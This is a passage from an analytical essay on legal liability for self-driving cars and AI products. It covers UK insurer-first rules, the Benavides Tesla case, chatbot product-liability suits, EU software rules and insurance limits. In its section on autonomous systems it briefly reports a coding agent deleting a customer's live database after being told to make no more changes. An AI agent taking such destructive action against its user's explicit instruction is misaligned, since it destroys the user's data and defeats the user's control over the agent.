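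In *Benavides*, the court sanctioned Tesla over crash data only after a victim had sued. The British duty applies earlier, whether or not anyone sues. But it protects the regulator's access to information and does not guarantee that a victim's lawyer will see the same records.

### The person in the driver's seat

In an authorised car that can hand control back to a human, the person able to take over is the "user-in-charge". Section 47 protects that person from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. If the car runs a red light, the government can take action against the authorised self-driving entity.

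A user who ignores the car's demand to take over normally loses the immunity when the time allowed for taking over runs out. The car must allow enough time, and it must still deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. If an offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with that user, the user keeps the immunity for that offence. A user who tampers with the car to engage self-driving outside its authorised area also loses the immunity.

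The user's immunity does not determine who compensates the victim. If a user lost immunity by ignoring a demand to take control while the car's self-driving feature was engaged, the insurer would still have to pay an injured bystander.

### Calling a car "self-driving"

From 7 January 2027, companies may not use any of eight protected terms, including "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous", to market a vehicle to British users unless the government has listed or authorised the vehicle, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). They may still call a single function "autonomous emergency braking" if they do not suggest that the car drives itself.

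Unlike "Full Self-Driving", "Autopilot" contains no protected term, but it could still fall under section 79, which makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. Prosecutors would not have to prove that a buyer believed the claim or that anyone crashed. Section 79 is not yet in force.

### What applies in December 2026

| Part of the system | Position |
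|---|---|
| Insurer-first liability and recourse claims | In force since April 2021, for listed vehicles only |
| Extension of vehicle-tampering offenses to self-driving software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Permits for automated passenger services | Mostly in force since 15 May 2026 |
| Safety principles | Consultation closed on 9 September 2026 |
| Protected marketing terms | Start on 7 January 2027 |
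| Authorisation, company duties, sanctions and user immunity | Not in force |

The government has not yet authorised any vehicle under the 2024 Act. It cannot do so until both Houses of Parliament approve the safety principles, and it still has to consult on the details of the authorisation process. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for the full system.

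A pilot scheme for taxi and bus services without a safety driver, which opened to applications in May 2026, could bring the insurance rules into use sooner. Vehicles in the scheme must be listed under section 1 of the 2018 Act, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated vehicles government launches self driving pilot scheme*, and the insurer is liable first for a listed vehicle. But Popa reported that no operator in London had finished the first stage of the permit process by early September.

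### One crash, three ways to pay

Suppose an insured car hits a bystander, who was not at fault and needs £10 million in compensation.

In the first version, the driver was using driver assistance and looking at a phone. The bystander proves that the driver was careless, and the driver's insurer pays the full £10 million, because compulsory cover for injuries has no upper limit. If the car was also defective, the insurer can ask the manufacturer to contribute. Under the *Benavides* split, the insurer would recover £3.3 million and bear £6.7 million. In Britain, each party responsible for the same injury is normally liable to the victim for all of it, so the bystander does not have to collect two separate shares, as a bystander in Florida would.

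In the second version, the car is authorised, self-driving is engaged and the 2024 Act is fully in force. The insurer pays £10 million once the bystander shows that the car caused the accident. It can then try to recover the full amount from the manufacturer. If the insurer cannot prove a defect or negligence, and nobody else was at fault, it bears the whole loss and passes it on through premiums.

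The third version is the same, except that the owner knew about a safety-critical update and skipped it, which directly caused the crash. The insurer still pays the bystander £10 million. If the policy lets the insurer recover the full amount from the owner, the owner owes all of it, but if the owner has only £300,000, the insurer bears the remaining £9.7 million.

The insurer might then turn to the manufacturer and argue that the original software was defective. The manufacturer would reply that it had fixed the problem and the owner had ignored the fix. The insurer could make a good argument that the car should have blocked self-driving until the update was installed, much like the argument for a location lock on Autopilot.

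| Version | Who pays first | Who may pay in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | Driver's insurer, if the driver was careless | The insurer, with a contribution from the manufacturer if the car was defective |
| Self-driving engaged | Car's insurer, without proof of fault | The manufacturer if the insurer proves its case, otherwise the insurer |
| Self-driving with a skipped update | Car's insurer, without proof of fault | The owner as far as the policy and the owner's money allow, then mainly the insurer |

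### What "caused by" leaves open

The 2018 Act does not explain when a car has "caused" an accident. If a self-driving car brakes correctly for a child and the van behind runs into it, the braking contributed to the collision, but most people would blame the van's driver. If the car swerves around the child and hits a cyclist, the answer is less obvious. Courts will have to decide whether a car must have driven badly to have caused an accident, or whether it is enough that its movement led to the injury.

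Insurers will also need evidence of who was driving. The 2018 Act does not cover recording crash data or giving people access to it (Herbert Smith Freehills, *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act*). Section 14 of the 2024 Act will let the government require companies to share data with insurers, among others. That data could help an insurer bring a recourse claim, and would help it check whether it owes anything.

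### Back to product liability

A recourse claim against a manufacturer will usually rely on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, Britain's strict product liability law. Under section 3, a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect, a test that resembles Florida's consumer-expectations test. The 2024 Act may change what people are entitled to expect. A manufacturer could argue that the public is entitled to expect only a careful and competent driver, and that even such drivers have accidents. If courts accept this, insurers will pay for some crashes without being able to recover the money from a manufacturer.

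It is also unclear how far the 1987 Act covers software, because the Act defines a product as goods or electricity. Software installed at the factory is fairly easy to treat as part of the car. An update delivered later over the internet is harder to fit into the definition, because the manufacturer supplies no new physical object.

The manufacturer also has a defense if scientific and technical knowledge at the time would not have allowed a producer to discover the defect. This could be important for driving software, which may fail only in a rare, untested combination of light, weather and traffic. But courts may apply this defense narrowly. In a 2001 case about blood infected with hepatitis C, the High Court refused to apply it to a known risk, even though the producers could not detect which bags were infected. An insurer could argue that everyone in the industry knows driving software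 sometimes misreads unusual scenes, so a manufacturer cannot use the defense just because it could not predict the particular scene.

The Law Commissions knew about these problems in 2022 but did not recommend special rules for cars. They thought courts could work out the meaning of "caused by" from real cases, as they do elsewhere in the law of negligence. They also saw software as a problem for product liability in general, and recommended a review of the whole subject so that cars would not end up with separate product liability rules.

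That position is reasonable for victims, who get paid while the insurer and the manufacturer argue. It is less convincing as a way to make manufacturers careful. If recourse claims are too uncertain or expensive to bring, people who buy insurance will bear the cost of unsafe software, and the pressure on manufacturers will have to come from the regulator or from higher premiums for their cars.

The Law Commission of England and Wales took up the wider review in 2025, which includes how the 1987 Act should treat software and AI. It planned to publish proposals for consultation in the second half of 2026. Any change to the Act would then need legislation.

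## What carries over to other autonomous systems

Many AI products now put someone in George McGee's position. A software agent is an AI program that carries out tasks such as changing code, sending emails or placing orders, and it may ask its user to approve each risky step. The user is then responsible for a system that does most of the work and is usually right.

### When a user clicks "approve"

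In *Benavides*, the driver's fault did not end Tesla's liability. Both sides agreed that the driver was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds, but the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida still let jurors consider whether Autopilot's design had made drivers complacent. The court's order records a finding by the federal safety regulator that Autopilot combined "weak usage controls and high control authority". An AI agent that can delete a company's files after one click fits that description fairly well.

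A developer would struggle to argue that it could not foresee that users would carelessly approve an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) warned that users of the company's coding agent may develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve. It also reported that confining the agent to a restricted part of the computer cut permission requests by 84 percent in internal use. A plaintiff suing another developer could cite this as evidence that the danger was known and a safer design existed.

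If courts ignored the design, the user could become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In her 2019 paper of that name, she argued that people with little control over an automated system may take the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The driver had been looking at her phone, but the NTSB also criticized Uber for doing too little to prevent that kind of inattention.

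There is a good case for holding users responsible too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in its *Benavides* brief that manufacturers do not have to make products foolproof, and that extra safeguards can create new dangers. A car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may also brake for hazards that aren't there, and the car behind may hit it. An agent that asks for approval too often may train its user to approve requests without reading them. A programmer who switches off all approvals and gives an agent access to the only copy of a database has taken a risk for which the agent's developer should not be liable.

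The user's mistake also matters more when the user is the one who loses money. A business that approves its agent's bad decision is like an injured driver rather than an injured bystander, so its own fault can reduce or eliminate its award.

### Terms of use and built-in limits

Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to highways, but the software let drivers use it on other roads. Many other AI products also let people do things that the terms of use prohibit.

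OpenAI has relied on its terms in disputes over ChatGPT. Scenarica's newsletter article *The Warning Label* reports that it did so in *Raine*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. In another dispute, a spokesperson pointed out that the terms tell users not to treat ChatGPT as their only source of medical guidance. Chambers' guide for lawyers, *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), predicts that disclaimers and licensing terms will "lose practical force long before verdict" once the plaintiff can show that the company could have designed the product differently.

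That prediction is plausible for consumer products. The court in *Benavides* said that the adequacy of a warning depends partly on how likely it is to reach the product's foreseeable users. Few people read terms of use, and bystanders never agreed to them. An age check, a spending limit or read-only access to a database works whether or not anyone has read the terms.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to make no more changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, a technical limit that doesn't depend on the agent following a written instruction.

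Built-in limits can prevent legitimate uses. A block on medical questions, unlike a disclaimer, stops a nurse from asking about drug doses. Developers also cannot stop people who download a model from removing its safeguards. A court should therefore consider whether a limit was practical for that product, as courts already do under Florida's risk-utility test.

### Is a wrong answer a design fault?

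A victim has a much easier case if an AI error counts as a manufacturing defect, meaning a departure from the intended design, because the victim doesn't have to propose a better design.

The *Benavides* plaintiffs tried this without evidence of any such departure in McGee's car. They argued that experts had not yet worked out how to classify mistakes in AI development and asked Judge Bloom to leave the question open. She called the argument "specious" and dismissed the claim.

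It is hard to decide what an AI model's intended design is. If it is the trained model itself, every accurate copy matches it, so a wrong answer is never a manufacturing defect. If the intended design is to give correct answers, every wrong answer is a manufacturing defect, and the developer has to pay for all the harm that wrong answers cause. The manufacturing defect category still makes sense for a corrupted copy or an update that installs incorrectly.

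Legal scholars were debating how product liability should apply to autonomous vehicles before any jury had held Tesla liable for an Autopilot crash. Mark Geistfeld's *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) distinguished crashes caused by a malfunction from crashes in which the system works as designed. The manufacturer would be strictly liable if a programming bug made the system malfunction, just as it is for a broken part. For other crashes, it would meet its design duty if testing before sale showed the car to be at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles, though it would still have to warn people of the remaining risk.

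Bryant Walker Smith, in *Automated Driving and Product Liability* (2017), thought existing law was imperfect but probably workable. In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin instead proposed that manufacturers pay for injuries arising from the operation of highly automated vehicles, without proof of a defect, once such vehicles made up a quarter of those on the road.

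Geistfeld's approach is hard to apply to a chatbot. Cars have an obvious measure of safety, injuries per mile, and a human driver to compare them with. A general-purpose model may write a poem and then discuss a drug dose, and no single measure covers both. The National Law Review adds that developers may resist design claims because nobody can trace a particular output to a particular piece of programming.

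Plaintiffs can often avoid that problem by criticizing the product around the model. The *Benavides* plaintiffs did not need to work out why the car detected the Tahoe but did not brake, because they could argue that Autopilot should have been unavailable on that road. Someone suing over an agent could argue that it should not have been able to spend more than £10,000 without a second person's approval.

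### Chatbots as products

All of this assumes that software is a product. The leading American ruling on this question comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to characters on the company's chatbot app. The company argued that the app was a service, so product liability did not apply.

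In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) let most of the claims continue. It noted that courts do not generally treat ideas, words or information as products. But in an earlier Florida case, a court had treated the Lyft app as a product when a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed the app had distracted the driver. That claim concerned how the app worked, not any idea it expressed.

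The court made the same distinction between content and design for Character A.I. Garcia objected to content, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent material and had characters with human mannerisms. The court held that the app was a product to the extent that her claims arose from design defects like these. It was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

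The ruling could also affect companies that supply models to other developers. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and helped integrate its models, and the court found these allegations enough for a claim against Google as a component manufacturer.

The case settled before anyone had to prove those allegations. The court had refused to let the defendants seek an early appeal, according to the National Law Review. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) treats the product question as still open. That is a fair description of American law, although the *Garcia* court did answer the question for the design claims before it.

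Later cases have not settled the question. The California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped several lawsuits against OpenAI and paused challenges to the complaints. In *Lyons*, a separate federal case, the judge refused to pause the lawsuit while similar state claims went ahead (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

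Developers are still contesting product liability claims over chatbots. In suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT cannot be a product at all, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Google takes a narrower position in a case about its Gemini chatbot. It argues that the plaintiffs present claims about output as claims about design, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026).

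Google's argument is harder to answer. How a chatbot speaks is a design choice, but users experience it only through what it writes. If courts decide this output is protected speech, most injury claims would probably fail, as AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues. A missing age check or spending limit is easier to separate from speech.

Plaintiffs also have claims that do not depend on whether software counts as a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. In July a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over false statements by its Bard chatbot, Claims Journal reported. Defamation law fits that complaint more naturally than product liability does, since the harm came from the words themselves.

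### Europe's answer

American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product, but European Union legislation has settled that it is. Directive 2024/2853 covers software whether it runs on a device or over the internet. The rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and each member state must write them into its own law. They exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

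The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant can also get a rebuttable presumption of a defect or its causal role by showing that it is likely. These rules would have helped the *Benavides* plaintiffs, who needed an outside researcher to recover crash data.

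While a product remains under its manufacturer's control, the manufacturer can be liable for a harmful update or for failing to supply a necessary security update. It cannot use contract terms to exclude liability to an injured person. But the directive's introductory text says that information is not a product, so European courts may still have to separate a chatbot's design from its content.

### What an insurer needs before it can pay first

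The British system spares victims much of this difficulty because the insurer pays before anyone proves a defect. But it relies on conditions that are easy to overlook because cars already meet most of them. The table compares a pavement delivery robot, a tool that helps doctors read scans, and an agent that buys supplies for a business.

| Condition | Delivery robot | Diagnostic tool | Purchasing agent |
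|---|---|---|---|
| A defined class of systems | Easy to define | Possible through medical device rules | Hard to define |
| Compulsory cover | Would need a new rule | Could build on doctors' or hospitals' cover | None |
| An identifiable accident | Usually | Often disputed | Often disputed |
| Usable logs | Yes | Usually | Yes, if the developer keeps them |
| Claims data for pricing | Limited | Limited | Very little |
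| Bounded losses | Yes, at walking pace | For one patient, but a fault can repeat | No natural limit |
| A solvent company to claim against | Depends on the maker | Often | Depends on the developer |

Delivery robots are the most similar to autonomous vehicles. If one knocks someone over, the accident is obvious, and the robot's cameras have probably recorded it. The government would need to make insurance compulsory and specify which robots the rule covered.

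When an AI diagnostic tool makes a mistake, it is hard to establish how much harm the mistake caused. Suppose the tool and the doctor both miss a tumor, and another hospital finds it a year later. The patient was already ill, so the insurer needs to know how much harm the delay did and whether a good doctor would have caught the tumor without the tool. The insurer would have to answer these questions about causation even if it paid claims without proof of fault.

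Pricing insurance is another obstacle. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), by Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with a human benchmark based on more than 200 billion miles. Waymo had nine property damage claims, 88 percent fewer than the approximately 78 expected of human drivers, and two injury claims, 92 percent fewer than the approximately 26 expected.

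Even these figures are quite uncertain. With only two injury claims, a standard 95 percent interval for the true reduction runs from about 72 to 99 percent, and it gives little information about rare, very expensive crashes. But an insurer can at least start with miles driven and a huge record of human claims. An AI purchasing agent has no unit of use equivalent to a mile, and its developer may replace the underlying model before a year's claims have come in.

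Insurers are already limiting their exposure to AI losses. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI developer's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once. Car crashes mostly happen one at a time, but a flawed model can fail in the same way for all its customers simultaneously.

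Despite these exclusions, some insurers in the Lloyd's of London market sell cover specifically for AI failures. But because this market is voluntary, insurers can choose their customers and cap what they pay, while a British motor insurer must provide unlimited cover for injuries to other people.

### The £2 million purchasing mistake

Suppose the purchasing agent misreads a specification and orders £2 million of the wrong components, which the supplier will not take back. The mistake causes no injury or physical damage. An employee approved the order along with 40 others that day.

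Product liability rarely covers purely financial loss. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers death, injury and damage to private property, and the EU directive adds some kinds of data loss but not purely financial loss. American courts usually reach a similar result through the economic loss rule. One reason is that businesses can use contracts to decide who bears such losses. Another is that financial losses spread. If a client's factory stops, its customers may miss their own deadlines, and there is no obvious place to cut off the claims.

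The client therefore has to rely on its contract. Suppose it pays the agent's developer £30,000 a year, and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. The client recovers at most £30,000 and bears the other £1.97 million.

Insurer-first liability would pay the client but leave that contract in place. If the British rule covered purchasing agents, the insurer could bring only the claim that the client had against the developer, so it would pay £2 million and could recover only £30,000. It would have to pass the rest on through premiums, and the developer would have little reason to be more careful.

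The contract's limit does not bind people outside the contract, but they still need a legal claim that covers financial loss. Nippon Life is suing OpenAI for $10.3 million after a woman used ChatGPT to try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled with the insurer. According to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026), she filed dozens of motions that courts found had no legitimate purpose. The article argues that this is a product liability case because the failure lay in ChatGPT's design. Even if the article is right about the design, the economic loss rule remains a serious obstacle.

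A misrepresentation claim may work better for a customer who relied on a company's promises. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) describes a claim that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's ability to give reliable business and legal advice. Such a claim can cover lost money, but it would be harder for Nippon Life because it was not the one relying on ChatGPT.

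### Strict liability for advanced AI

Some proposals would use liability to prevent much larger disasters. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that ordinary damages give developers too little reason to avoid a catastrophe. A company cannot pay more than it owns, and nobody can sue after human extinction. Weil proposes strict liability for dangerous AI activities, compulsory insurance and punitive damages for near misses.

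Suppose an AI system causes $10 million of damage in an incident that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster was:

$1 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $100 million

Weil would make the developer pay punitive damages for that risk, even if nobody had acted recklessly. Florida law would allow punitive damages only for gross negligence or intentional misconduct, and its usual cap would limit the award to $30 million. Legislators or courts would have to change those rules to adopt Weil's proposal.

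The estimate is a bigger problem. If another expert puts the chance at 1 in a million, the $100 million becomes $1 million, and the jury has no record of past disasters to help it choose between the two estimates. Insurers would face the same uncertainty when setting premiums. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), point to cybersecurity, where insurance has improved companies' security less than its supporters hoped.

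Nuclear power offers a partial model. American law requires reactor operators to buy about $500 million of insurance for each site and to share the cost of a larger accident, up to roughly $16 billion across the industry. Insurers can take part because the law limits what they owe. A similar fund for AI could pay victims of a serious accident, but capping liability would weaken the pressure Weil wants to put on developers.

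Strict liability is easier to introduce without compulsory insurance. Victims would not have to prove a design defect, and it could work for accidents where a large developer can afford the damages. It would do less for someone harmed by a small company with few assets. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, raises the opposite worry, that lawsuits could overwhelm the AI industry even under existing law.

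Bills in Congress would change liability in different ways. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law. It would also restrict developers' use of contracts to avoid liability. Classifying AI systems as products would settle the question from *Garcia*, but plaintiffs would still have to show what was wrong with the system.

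Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish how the systems work and where they fail. A patient harmed by the diagnostic tool might then have a claim only against the doctor. That makes sense if the doctor can realistically check the tool's work. It makes much less sense if the hospital bought the tool so that the doctor could read twice as many scans, which leaves less time to check each one.
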